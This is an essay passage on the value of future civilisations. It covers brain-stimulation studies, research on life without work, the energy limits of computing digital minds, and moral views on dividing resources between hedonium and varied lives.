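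In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode to relieve chronic pain. She found that it could also produce erotic feelings. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to adjust the control. The sensations came with anxiety, and she sometimes begged her relatives to keep the stimulator from her.

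Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, explains such cases by separating wanting, which drives an animal to pursue something, from liking, the pleasure of having it. To measure liking in rats, he watches their faces. Like human babies, they lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger once thought to produce pleasure, will starve beside a full dish because they make no effort to eat. But if someone puts sugar in their mouths, they lick their lips as much as ever.

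Berridge and Elliot Valenstein (1991) found the opposite combination in rats. Electrically stimulating part of the brain made the rats eat eagerly, but they did not lick their lips more when given sweet and bitter tastes, and if anything they showed more signs of disgust. The stimulation had apparently made them want food without making them like it better.

Rapid pressing therefore shows that the current makes an animal press again, but not how the current feels. Each burst might renew the urge for another without satisfying it, as Heath's narcoleptic patient described. Ordinary appetites usually subside once the need behind them is met, as hunger does after eating, but the current meets no such need, so nothing ends the pressing.

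Electrodes may still be able to produce pleasure. In *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (2012), Matthis Synofzik and colleagues describe a man with a brain stimulator for severe anxiety and compulsions. He felt so much happier at higher settings that he asked to leave the clinic with the current turned up, although the strongest setting overwhelmed him. Berridge's group has also found small areas in rats' brains where certain drugs increase the signs of liking. But the human evidence comes from a handful of patients, none in a controlled trial, and rats' facial expressions are only indirect evidence of what they feel. Anyone hoping to build hedonium would have to target liking, because targeting the system that keeps rats pressing a lever might produce craving on a vast scale instead.

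### Living without a job

No one has lived in a solved world, but many people have no job or don't need one. In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), Chan, Bales and colleagues at Google DeepMind review research on several such groups to learn how people might fare if AI took over most paid work.

The best causal evidence comes from events that workers didn't choose. When a factory closes, even healthy and capable employees lose their jobs, so researchers can separate the effects of job loss from the traits of people who tend to lose jobs. These studies show that job loss harms mental health and life satisfaction. In Denmark, which has a generous welfare system, workers who lost their jobs in plant closures were 79 per cent more likely to die in that year, and still 11 per cent more likely twenty years later. Researchers have also compared countries with different retirement rules and found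 that early retirement causes cognitive decline.

Some research suggests that unemployed people feel about as good from day to day as people with jobs, even though they are much less satisfied with their lives. The usual explanation is that many people don't enjoy working and the unemployed have more time for leisure. Unemployment therefore looks much worse if we give weight to people's own judgement of their lives than if, like hedonists, we count only their feelings.

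Part of that loss comes from what other people expect. When unemployed Germans reached retirement age, they became more satisfied with their lives, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. In a wider European study, depression fell by 23 per cent when people passed the early retirement age. Retirement seems to relieve unemployed people of the shame of not working. In Britain, unemployment does less harm to people whose partners or neighbours are also out of work. These findings are encouraging for a solved world, where nobody would have a job and so nobody would need to feel ashamed of not having one.

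Over 90 per cent of American retirees are satisfied with their lives. One study followed people through retirement and found that about 70 per cent stayed much as they had been, about 25 per cent felt worse for a time and then recovered, and about 5 per cent improved. It found no group that declined permanently, but it included only people who lived for at least about eight years after retiring. The 20 to 30 per cent of workers who feel forced to retire do worse, even after researchers allow for health and income. They may also differ in ways that nobody measured, so feeling forced out may not be the cause.

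Older people who volunteer tend to be more satisfied, have a stronger sense of purpose and be in better health. The association appears with as little as one hour a week and grows little beyond two. It is stronger for people who do several kinds of volunteering and for those who feel appreciated. People with hobbies, especially active ones, tend to have better mental health and less physical decline. Chan and colleagues take these findings to show that other activities can replace much of what work provides. They may be right, but healthy and cheerful people are also more likely to volunteer or take up a hobby such as dancing. The finding about appreciation also raises the question of whether volunteers would benefit as much if everyone knew a machine could do their work better.

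In the American and Swedish studies that Chan and colleagues review, 85 to 89 per cent of lottery winners kept working after their win, though many took long breaks or cut their hours. The average prize ranged from just under $400,000 in the Swedish study to $7.2 million in an American one, but many individual prizes may have been modest. Lotteries are a good way to study how money affects people because winning is a matter of chance. Still, winners may keep their jobs from caution or habit, or because their friends are all at work, so the results don't prove that people want to work, as is sometimes claimed. Winners also still have jobs in which other people need what they do.

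The evidence from retirement has the same problem. Many people regard retirement as a reward for decades of work, so some of their contentment may come from having been useful. Someone born in a solved world would not have those decades of work behind them. The studies show that people can live well without a job in a society built around jobs, but Suits and Bostrom would need evidence that people can live well in a world where no one needs to work.

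### What this can show about redesigned minds

Engineers could alter most of what these psychologists measured. They could give everyone the flat pattern of enjoyment, erase the tally that makes people feel they have had enough, or strengthen liking without changing wanting. This research would be very useful to them because it shows what each change would do. But each change would also make the findings less relevant to the resulting mind. For example, someone with an edited mind would have no reason to stop listening to a chorus just because ordinary people tire of it after twenty hearings.

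The changes might be harder to separate than Yudkowsky assumed when he proposed deleting the mechanism that returns people to a fixed level of happiness. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* argues that adaptation is a diverse set of processes, and that social scientists have treated it too much like the dulling of a sense. Ceasing to notice a warm room is very different from losing interest in an ambition one has outgrown. A person might gladly give up the first but want to keep the second, because losing interest sometimes reflects good judgement about what is worth doing.

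Psychology can still weaken some arguments about which tastes to keep by correcting assumptions about what a life would feel like. If people overestimate how dull repetition will be, their horror at Peer's table legs is a poor guide even to how an ordinary carver would feel. If compulsive pressing can occur with little pleasure, Olds and Milner's rats don't show that wireheading would be blissful.

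People who agree on the psychological findings could still disagree about what to do. Suppose engineers could remove wanting and leave liking intact. People might then enjoy whatever came to them and never pursue anything. Berridge's experiments help explain how such people could exist. Whether it would be good to become one of them depends on whether pursuing things has value beyond the pleasure it brings, and we can't find that out by measuring present tastes.

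## What each kind of enjoyment costs

In the earlier comparison of new and repeated experiences, a new one used 5 units of resources and a repeat used 1. Both figures were invented, and a different ratio could have reversed the recommendation. But every mind needs energy, and physicists know something about how little it could use, so we can replace some of the guesswork with real numbers.

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 175 kilowatt-hours a year. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. A civilisation that captured all of this power and used it only for brains could run about 1.9 × 10^25 of them, more than two million billion times the present human population.

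Brains also need bodies, and people want houses, heating and transport. People today use more than 2,000 watts each on average, and at that rate the Sun would support only about a hundredth as many people. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect a digital mind to cost much less than a human brain and body, partly because virtual goods, such as a simulated run along a beach, are cheaper than physical ones.

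### The least energy a thought could take

The energy a digital mind would use depends on how much computation it needs and how much energy each step takes. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the amount of computation in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He counted floating point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 a second would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, and less than 10 per cent likely that more than 10^21 would be needed.

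Carlsmith calls these numbers back-of-the-envelope calculations, and his methods give widely different results. Scaling up from computer models of the retina gave him anywhere from 10^12 to 10^20 operations a second for the whole brain. He also assumes that somebody has written the right software, and that the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough. One researcher who simulated a brain had no room to store the 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith was estimating the computation needed to do what a brain can do. Enjoying a cup of tea might take far less, or need something he didn't count.

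For the energy of each step, the usual starting point is a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. *Quantum Thermodynamics* (2019), a textbook, explains it with a bit that has to end up as 1. An engineer who knows that the bit is 0 can flip it, and one who knows that it is 1 can leave it alone, and in principle neither wastes any energy. An engineer who doesn't know needs a single procedure that turns both 0 and 1 into 1. Two possible states then become one. Since total disorder can't decrease, the surroundings have to take up the difference as heat, which amounts to at least

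kT ln 2

for each bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules.

Carlsmith calculated how many operations a second 20 watts could power at this limit, which depends on how many bits each operation erases. The last column of the table shows the power that a mind needing 10^15 operations a second would draw, based on his figures.

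| Bits erased per operation | Most operations per second on 20 watts | Power for 10^15 operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| One | 7 × 10^21 | 3 microwatts |
| Eight | about 10^21 | 20 microwatts |
| As many as in current multiplier circuits | about 10^19 | 2 milliwatts |

Even if each digital mind used 2 milliwatts, the Sun could power ten thousand times as many of them as brains. But no computer is close to that efficiency yet. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) predicted that chips would reach Landauer's limit in 15 to 60 years if they kept improving at the same rate. The range is wide because it is unclear how many bits a computation discards. One could count every transistor in the chip, or only the 64 bits that a typical result overwrites. Chips also lose energy without erasing anything. According to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014), conventional chips lose 30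 to 60 per cent of their energy in wires and the repeaters that boost signals along them.

### Slow minds and cold ones

Landauer's limit applies to slow erasure. Several experiments cited in *Speed limit for a highly irreversible process and tight finite-time Landauer's bound* (2022) suggest that erasing a bit in a time τ costs at least

kT ln 2 + C/τ

where C depends on the equipment, though the paper derives a different formula for very fast erasure. Suppose the extra cost equals Landauer's minimum when erasing takes a microsecond. The total is then twice the minimum. If the engineers allow ten microseconds, it falls to 1.1 times the minimum, and if they allow only a tenth of a microsecond, it rises to 11 times. A civilisation short of energy but not of time would therefore run its minds slowly, as Egan's poorer Copies have to run. They would get more thoughts from each joule and needn't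 notice the difference.

Erasing information also takes less energy at lower temperatures, which suggests that a civilisation should wait to use its energy. The radiation left over from the Big Bang is now at 2.7 kelvin and will eventually fall to about 10^−30 of that. Anders Sandberg and colleagues argued in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) that a civilisation could do up to 10^30 times as much computing if it stored its energy until then. They offered this as a reason why we see no aliens, who might all be dormant. If they were right, the energy used for any pleasure now could instead support a vast number of later ones.

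Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, found that the argument wrongly assumes that the disorder from erasing bits has to go into the background radiation. The universe is full of other things that could take it. For example, an engine running between a hot object and a colder one can power the erasing and push the disorder into the colder one. The civilisation uses up negentropy, the amount by which its materials fall short of complete disorder. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of data at any temperature, so the civilisation gains nothing by waiting for the universe to cool.

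A civilisation would gain from waiting only after it had taken control of all the matter it could reach and brought it all to equilibrium. Bennett and colleagues add that the same holds for projects that aren't computations, such as works of art made by moving matter around a galaxy. They acknowledge that their model leaves out much of cosmology, but their reply refutes the argument as Sandberg's group stated it, so the energy needed to erase bits is no reason to postpone enjoyment for a trillion years.

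### New experiences in a mind of fixed size

If a new experience takes five times as much energy as a repeat, the extra energy goes into making the new thing, because a reader's brain uses roughly 20 watts whether the novel is new or familiar. Suppose a novel takes 4,000 hours to write and 10 hours to read. If it has only one reader, the first reading takes 4,010 hours of brain time, counting the writing, and a second reading takes 10. When the writing time is divided among a thousand readers, each first reading takes 14 hours, and with a million readers it takes barely more than 10.

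A solitary mind therefore needs far more resources to enjoy novelty than each member of a large population does, provided that people are happy with things that are new only to them. People can't share the resources needed for a first discovery in this way. A mathematician who wants to prove something that no one has proved before has to work through all her own failed attempts.

New experiences also take up memory. A mind of fixed size that keeps having them must eventually erase old memories to make room. Even if it replaced a billion bits every second, Landauer's minimum power for the erasure at body temperature would be only 3 trillionths of a watt. The drawback is that the mind forgets. To keep all its old memories while adding new ones, it would have to grow.

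### Minds that keep growing

If a mind's power use starts at 20 watts and keeps doubling, it reaches about 20 kilowatts after ten doublings and about 3.9 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun emits, after 84. How long this takes depends on how its power use grows.

| How the mind's power use grows | Time until it needs the whole Sun |
|---|---|
| By 2 per cent a year | 2,900 years |
| Doubles every century | 8,400 years |
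| Doubles every thousand years | 84,000 years |
| By 20 watts every century | 1.9 × 10^27 years |

The time in the last row is far longer than the Sun will shine. In five billion years, when the Sun is near its end, a mind whose power use grows by 20 watts a century would be using about a gigawatt, the output of one large power station. A civilisation could easily power a great many minds like that.

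Sharing the Sun makes surprisingly little difference to minds that double. If ten billion of them divided its output equally, each could still double about 51 times. A hundred billion stars like the Sun would allow a single mind about 37 more doublings than the Sun alone would. A mind spread across a galaxy probably could not think as one, though, because light takes tens of thousands of years to cross that distance.

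Greater efficiency helps in the same limited way. Each thousandfold increase in computing per joule lets a mind double its computing ten more times. If a mind began with 10^15 operations a second on 20 watts, improving its hardware to Landauer's limit would allow between 13 and 23 more doublings. At one doubling a century, that would take one or two thousand years. Like Yudkowsky's calculation about the atoms in the universe, this suggests that no civilisation could sustain exponential growth.

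A person can learn for a lifetime on 20 watts, so complex novelty need not take more energy than a civilisation can supply. The energy needed becomes prohibitive if we assume that a mind must keep doubling in size to find things worth learning. If Yudkowsky is right that some ideas won't fit in a small brain, minds will need to grow at some point, but he doesn't show that each new idea needs a brain twice as large as the last.

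### Whether small minds are a bargain

Someone who defends simple pleasures could save energy by choosing a mind no larger than necessary. Shulman and Bostrom point out that large parts of the human brain contribute little to its awareness. Much of the cortex processes fine visual detail, for example, yet blind people seem just as aware as people with perfect sight. They also note that many theories of consciousness, when spelled out in enough detail to program, seem to allow extremely simple systems to be conscious.

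Whether the smallest minds produce the most well-being per unit of resources depends on how quickly well-being grows with the resources a mind uses. Suppose a civilisation has 100 units of resources. If well-being grows as the square root of resources, one mind that uses all 100 units has a well-being of 10, while a hundred minds that use 1 unit each have a total of 100. If well-being grows as the square of resources, the single mind has 10,000 and the hundred small ones still have 100. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds turned out to be the most efficient.

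The choice between growth and repetition depends partly on how a mind's well-being scales with the resources it uses. If well-being grows more slowly than resource use, simple minds produce more well-being per unit of resources than growing ones, as people usually assume. If it grows faster, a hedonist should build a few enormous minds, which might well have room for the complexity Yudkowsky wants. No evidence yet favours either relation.

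### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing bits, so a computer that never erased any could in principle avoid it. Most ordinary operations erase bits. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its input bits are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. *Design of Reversible Computing Systems; Large Logic, Languages, and Circuits* (2023) explains how Landauer embedded this operation in one that loses no information, now known as a Toffoli gate. It takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. Applying it again restores the original bits.

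Landauer still believed that any useful computation would have to erase something, even if only its intermediate results. The physicist Charles Bennett, one of the critics of the waiting argument, showed in 1973 that this isn't necessary. In his method, the computer runs forwards and keeps all its intermediate results. It then copies the answer onto blank memory and runs backwards, a step called uncomputing, which undoes the intermediate results one at a time and leaves the copied answer.

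The energy savings could be very large, but reversible machines can't avoid using some energy, because they make errors and correcting an error means erasing bits. Suppose one operation in a million goes wrong and each correction erases a hundred bits. A mind that needs 10^15 operations a second would then erase 10^11 bits a second, which takes at least 0.3 billionths of a watt. That is a ten-thousandth of the lowest figure in the table of Landauer's limits. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review of the field, identifies resetting memory as another remaining use of energy.

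Reversible machines may also need more memory or time. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* cites proofs that any computation can be made reversible, but in some models the memory needed grows as the square of the original, and in others the time grows exponentially. Carlsmith found experts who thought these overheads manageable, though some controversy remains. Reversible logic saves little energy on conventional chips because they use so much of their energy to move signals. Engineers have built superconducting circuits that use less energy than Landauer's limit, but only at 4 kelvin.

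Repetition has a small advantage on such a machine. A mind that ended each day in exactly the state in which it began could repeat that day forever with nothing to erase except errors. A mind that remembered each day would need blank memory to store it. But given the figure of 3 trillionths of a watt, new memories take so little power that this is a poor reason to prefer repetition.

If engineers reversed each small operation in a mind's computation as soon as they had its result, the mind would continue as normal. But if they let someone hear a whole concert and then ran the entire computation backwards, she would return to the state she was in when she sat down, with no memory of the music unless they had first copied that memory. Nobody knows whether the backward run would also be an experience, so it is hard to say whether the engineers would have saved half the energy or given her a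 second experience.

### Whether a replay is an experience

A civilisation might hope to save even more energy by recording a happy hour and playing it back. To play the record back, a computer only has to load each stored state of the mind in turn, whereas running the program again repeats every operation and so uses as much energy as the first run. Copying known bits onto blank memory can in principle use no energy. The computer can then use the record to clear each state before loading the next, so it never has to erase an unknown bit.

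Such a replay would use very few resources, but it may contain no experience. In a running mind, the taste of the tea causes the pleasure that follows. In a replay, the pleasure follows only because it is next in the record. If someone swapped the tea for vinegar halfway through, the running mind would react, but the replay would still show pleasure. Similarly, Bostrom's computer with unreliable gates may produce no experience even when it gives the right outputs by luck.

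The record contains the right states in the right order even when nobody is playing it. If that is enough, whatever causes the states, then playing the record adds nothing, and a civilisation could write down one perfect hour and never play it. *Permutation City* explores a similar idea. In one experiment, a Copy counts to ten while a computer works out his states in scrambled order, and he notices nothing odd. That isn't much evidence for the idea, since a film of a man counting to ten wouldn't show him noticing anything odd either.

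The causal view is more plausible, though no theory of consciousness is secure enough to rule out the other view. If the causal view is correct, a civilisation that wants a pleasure to occur a thousand times has to run the mind a thousand times, although it has to invent the experience only once.

### What company costs

Simulating people who interact may take more computing power than simulating people who live alone. Online games have a similar problem. A hundred players scattered across a virtual landscape each need updates only from the server, but when they gather in one square, every player's computer also has to show what the other ninety-nine are doing, which makes 4,950 pairs of players. Simulated people would also have to form an idea of one another, and a friend is much more complicated to model than a rock. If engineers could make people who live alone as happy as people who live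 together, a hedonist might have to prefer the solitary lives, because the same computing power could support more of them.

The argument is right that a maximiser can't assume company is worth the resources it takes, but its estimate of those resources is probably too high. The number of pairs grows as the square of the population only if everybody meets everybody. If each of a million people has 150 friends, there are 75 million friendships, or 75 per person, and that ratio stays the same as the population grows. Human brains already model friends and family on their 20 watts. Living together also saves some resources, since a thousand villagers can share one simulated beach, while a thousand people living alone would need one each.

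Distance may be a more serious problem. Computers already use more energy for communication than for computation, and minds in different solar systems would have to wait years for a reply. A civilisation that wanted close friendships would need to keep friends near one another, which would limit how it could use its more distant stars.

Suppose a sociable life takes 1.5 times the resources of a solitary one. A hedonist would then choose company only if it raised enjoyment per life by at least half. Someone who values friendship itself might choose it even if solitary people were just as happy. This resembles the question about contact with reality, but here the sacrifice is definite, because the same resources would support a third fewer lives.

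### Pleasure and pain per joule

A hedonist judging whether a large future would be good also needs to know how much energy it takes to produce pain. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman defines H as the units of pleasure per joule that the best possible hardware could produce, and D as the units of pain per joule that hardware designed for pain could produce. He expects H and D to be equal "by symmetry". Injuries may hurt people more than sex pleases them, but he attributes this to evolution, because an animal can lose all its future offspring in a moment and can never gain as many so quickly. Engineers who only wanted as much pleasure as possible would have no reason to copy this imbalance.

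Whether pleasure and pain can be produced equally efficiently matters even if pain is rare. If a civilisation used 60 joules on hedonium for every 40 that went into producing pain, equal efficiency would leave it 20 units ahead. If pain were twice as efficient, the civilisation would be 20 units behind, and it would need to use more than two-thirds of the energy on pleasure to come out ahead.

One of Shulman's readers gave a physical reason to doubt the symmetry between pleasure and pain. Far more states of a body are deadly than healthy, so if pleasure goes with orderly states and pain with disorderly ones, pleasure should use more negentropy. Shulman replied that evolution attached pain to damage because this was useful to animals, and that an artificial mind could feel pleasure in any state its designers chose. That seems right for minds cut off from the world. But another reader pointed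 out that if minds care about the outside world and know the truth about it, pleasing them takes as much negentropy as arranging the world to suit them. Contact with reality might therefore take more negentropy than almost anything else a civilisation could give its minds.

Knutsson (2017) objects that Shulman's question has no clear meaning. He asks the reader to imagine comparing the energy-efficiency of fear and pride, in units called "fearons" and "pridons". Nobody could do this without knowing what counts as one unit of each. One proposed unit for pleasure is the smallest difference that a person can notice. This is imprecise even for people, and it could be badly misleading for purpose-built hardware, because a machine might register enormous numbers of tiny differences without feeling anything we would recognise as great pleasure.

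Knutsson also notes that efficiency is different from intensity, so H and D could be equal even if the worst pains were far more intense than the best pleasures. H and D account only for the resources needed to run the hardware, and designing and building something that suffers might be much easier than building something that is happy.

In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, Magnus Vinding asks what justifies assuming symmetry. He finds it plausible that no experience is better than a completely undisturbed one. If so, pleasures have no positive quantity, and H has nothing to measure. The philosopher Ole Martin Moen is more sympathetic to Shulman's approach. In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, he argues that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences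 vary.

Even if Moen is right, H and D remain undefined until someone finds a zero point and a unit on that dimension. People knew that hot and cold were opposites long before they had thermometers. Knutsson's objection is therefore sound, but it gives no reason to think that pain is more efficient than pleasure. Shulman offered equality only as a default, and his critics have shown at most that nobody can yet confirm or correct it.

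### More well-being from the same energy

Shulman and Bostrom argue that some digital minds would be "super-beneficiaries", far better than people at turning resources into well-being. In their hypothetical example, the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. If each digital mind were as happy as the person, the same energy would produce 120 times as much happiness.

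Some of their other examples depend on which theory of well-being is true. On a hedonist theory, engineers could remove the hunger, boredom and tolerance that limit human pleasures, and perhaps create pleasures as intense as the pain of the worst tortures. On a desire theory, they could create minds that want only something trivial, such as for at least fourteen stars to exist. The universe already satisfies that desire, so pleasing such a mind takes almost no resources. On an objective list theory, digital minds could keep up more and deeper friendships than people can, or pursue huge projects without getting discouraged.

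Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run thousands or even millions of times faster than brains, and so fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. But running a mind twice as fast takes about twice as much hardware, so each year of experience uses about the same resources, and erasing bits faster takes extra energy. Speed is therefore useful to someone who wants more life before a deadline, but a civilisation that only wants the most experience from its energy should run its minds more slowly.

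*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the EA Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom count the ease of copying digital minds as a reason to call each one a super-beneficiary, when having many minds doesn't make any one of them more efficient. This matters when individuals' claims compete, but less to a civilisation that is adding up the total. The post's stronger objection concerns minds that never tire of a pleasure. On some objective list theories, the best lives contain a balance of different goods, and a mind that never had enough of one good might never move on to the others. Removing boredom could therefore make a mind less efficient by the standards of anyone who values balance, even though it would make it more efficient by a hedonist's.

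Nobody can measure enjoyment per joule. Engineers could in principle meter the energy that a mind uses, but they have no agreed unit of enjoyment and no reliable test of whether a new kind of mind enjoys anything. Suppose 20 watts could run either one mind that enjoys mathematics or ten thousand minds, at 2 milliwatts each, that enjoy tea. To choose between them, a hedonist would have to know whether the mathematician's pleasure was more than ten thousand times as great as a tea drinker's, and there is currently no way to find out.

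## How much a mixed future would give up

Because nobody can measure enjoyment per joule, a civilisation that put everything into one kind of enjoyment might pick the wrong one. It could divide its resources among hedonium, minds that keep learning, and people who like dinners, dancing and golf. The loss from dividing them depends on how fast the value of each kind levels off as that kind gets more resources.

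### An even split

Suppose a civilisation puts half its resources into hedonium and half into varied lives with friendship, games and discovery. A hedonist thinks that twice as much hedonium is twice as good, and that varied lives produce so little pleasure for the resources they use that they hardly count. By her standard, the civilisation achieves about 50 per cent of the value it could have achieved.

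A pluralist wants varied lives to exist and go well, but he thinks each addition matters less than the one before. If x is the share of resources that goes to such lives, suppose he values the result at

1 − e^(−10x)

where e is about 2.718. The value is 0 when x is 0, rises steeply at first and never passes 1. At an even split it is 0.993, so he gets over 99 per cent of the maximum. The table gives each person's result for other divisions.

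| Share for varied lives | Hedonist's result | Pluralist's result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1% | 99% | 10% |
| 10% | 90% | 63% |
| 23% | 77% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 99% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

The pluralist loses little by sharing because he gets most of what he wants from the first resources he receives. The first 1 per cent adds nearly 10 points to his result, while another 1 per cent after the halfway mark adds less than a tenth of a point. The hedonist loses one point for every 1 per cent he gives up.

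The 10 in the formula is invented, and the pluralist's result depends heavily on it. If it were 1, value would level off much more slowly, and half the resources would give him only 62 per cent of his maximum. The hedonist would lose less if varied lives produced pleasure reasonably efficiently. If they produced a fifth as much pleasure per joule as hedonium, an even split would give her 60 per cent of her maximum.

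### Fussy and easygoing views

In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research group Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) call moral views like the hedonist's "fussy" and views like the pluralist's "easygoing". On a fussy view, few possible futures come close to the best achievable one, and on an easygoing view many do. More exactly, they consider the futures humanity might reach if it survives and nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best one. A view is fussy if only a very small proportion of these futures, say less than 1 per cent, are worth at least half as much as the best.

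Moorhouse and MacAskill define "half as much" by a gamble. Extinction counts as 0 and the best feasible future as 1, so a future is worth less than half if a coin toss between the best future and extinction would be better than that future for certain. In one test case, "common-sense utopia", a hundred billion happy people live much as they please, with hardly any suffering and nature restored. Anyone who rates this future below half has to prefer the coin toss. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this preference is not intuitive, but they conclude that most plausible views are fussy.

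The simplest fussy views are unbounded, which means that there is no limit to how good a future could be. If value also rises in proportion to resources, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of what was possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect a few uses of resources to be far better than nearly all the rest, so a civilisation would have to use those galaxies in almost exactly the best way to achieve most of the possible value.

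Their evidence for this is mixed. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, though they suspect he was exaggerating. They also cite a survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is some evidence of how people remember the peaks of their lives, but very little evidence of what a joule could produce in a mind designed for intense enjoyment. A better reason is that matter can be arranged in an astronomical number of ways, and it would be surprising if many of them were nearly as good as the best.

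If one use is vastly better than the others, an even split between two uses wastes half of the possible value, and an even split between five wastes four-fifths. For someone with unbounded values, uncertainty about which use is best doesn't make an even split better on average. Suppose she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that hedonium is best and a 40 per cent chance that ever-growing minds are, and that whichever is second best is worthless. Putting everything into hedonium gives her 60 per cent of the maximum on average, while an even split gives her 50 per cent for certain. Her only reason to divide the resources would be to avoid the 40 per cent chance of getting nothing.

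A future with half the maximum possible value might still be extremely good. Moorhouse pointed out in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a question session on the EA Forum, that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best could be far better than the present world, and that its joys would be real. Another participant, who leans towards hedonism, doubted that society should aim at a narrow target it will probably miss, and preferred steady improvement from wherever it is.

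### Why value might not level off

A view is usually easygoing only if value is bounded, as in the pluralist's formula. But Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even most bounded views are fussy.

One reason is the size of the universe. Suppose the pluralist cares about varied lives wherever they are, and distant aliens already live a great many of them. Our civilisation could then move the total only a tiny way along his curve, and any short stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight. Halving our contribution would therefore roughly halve the difference we made, as it does for the hedonist. The pluralist can avoid this by counting only what our civilisation adds. But then he might choose one option even though another gave the universe a better chance of doing well, which is odd for someone who cares about varied lives.

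Suffering raises a further difficulty if the pluralist totals good and bad separately, applies to each total a curve that levels off, and then subtracts the bad from the good. Suppose he treats good and bad alike, and a utopia around one star is enough to bring the value of the good halfway to its upper limit. One star's worth of suffering would then bring the value of the bad halfway to its lower limit. In a civilisation spread over 10^22 stars, devoting one part in 10^22 to suffering would therefore cancel half of all the possible good. He would care much less about how many resources varied lives received than about whether anyone living them suffered, and some of the lives people want would include suffering, because they involve real danger and real grief.

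He could instead subtract the bad from the good first and apply the curve to what is left. This does make him easygoing. But if a million galaxies of suffering exactly balanced the happiness elsewhere, the future would be no better than extinction, and adding one happy solar system would make it mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this strange, which seems right.

Their argument is strong against the claim that a future's total value levels off early, but weaker against people who simply want certain things to exist. Someone who hopes people will still play string quartets in a million years doesn't need quartets in every galaxy, and she can have that hope without a theory of how good the whole universe is.

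### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest that the value of a future might be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. A future of happy, free clones would then be poor because it lacked diversity. In one of their examples, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.02.

To estimate how often this would happen, they treat each factor as an independent random number between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the expected product of N factors is 1/2^N, or about 0.03 for five. With five factors, a future better than 99.9 per cent of the others scores 0.48, and only about 1.5 per cent of futures are at least half as good.

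The result depends on the factors being independent, but a society wise enough to get one of them right may well get others right too. If all five always had the same score, the expected product would be 1/6, or about 0.17, more than five times as high as with independent factors.

The model counts against a future of pure hedonium if variety is one of the factors. Whether it favours dividing resources depends on whether the factors describe the whole civilisation or each life. Suppose the only two factors are bliss and variety. If they describe the civilisation, and each equals the share of resources devoted to it, then their product is x(1 − x), where x is the share devoted to bliss, and it is greatest at an even split. If they describe each life, hedonium gets the maximum score for bliss but zero for variety, so the product is zero and the half of the resources spent on it is wasted. The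 civilisation should then make lives that are both blissful and varied.

The model also can't represent a future that is worse than nothing, because multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 never gives a negative number. In such a future, people might spread wild-animal suffering to other planets or mistreat vast numbers of digital minds. Allowing negative factors wouldn't fix the model, because multiplying two of them would give a positive result.

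In the discussion thread, a reader objected that the series of essays assumes the future will be good on balance. Moorhouse agreed that it doesn't discuss negative futures, and said that he and MacAskill didn't think them unlikely or unimportant but had wanted to make a more focused argument about improving good futures. In *Better Futures*, the collected series, MacAskill (2025) adds that he would give suffering roughly four to ten times as much weight as happiness. If both took the same energy to produce, a civilisation that devoted between 9 and 20 per cent of its resources to suffering, depending on the weight, would cancel all the happiness it got from the rest. Anyone who uses the product model to compare ways of dividing resources therefore still has to add negative futures.

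### Hedging between moral views

Moral uncertainty seems a natural reason to divide resources between hedonium and varied lives. Suppose a civilisation thinks hedonism and pluralism are equally likely to be right, and scores each possible future from 0 to 100 on both views. Pure hedonium scores 100 on hedonism and 0 on pluralism, for an average of 50. An even split averages 75. The best division gives varied lives 23 per cent and averages 83, because giving them another 1 per cent would lower the hedonist score more than it raised the pluralist one. If the civilisation were 70 per cent confident in hedonism, it would give varied lives about 15 per cent, and above 91 per cent confidence it would give them nothing.

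The result of this calculation depends mostly on the choice of scale. The calculation assumes that as much is at stake for the hedonist as for the pluralist. If the hedonist's 100 points mattered more than ten times as much as the pluralist's, varied lives would again get nothing, even if the two were equally likely to be right.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is a mistake to scale every moral view so that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, anyone who learned of the discovery would have to give unbounded views less than a billionth of their former weight when choosing between options of a known size. It would be absurd for hedonists to lose nearly all their influence because the universe could hold more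 hedonium than expected.

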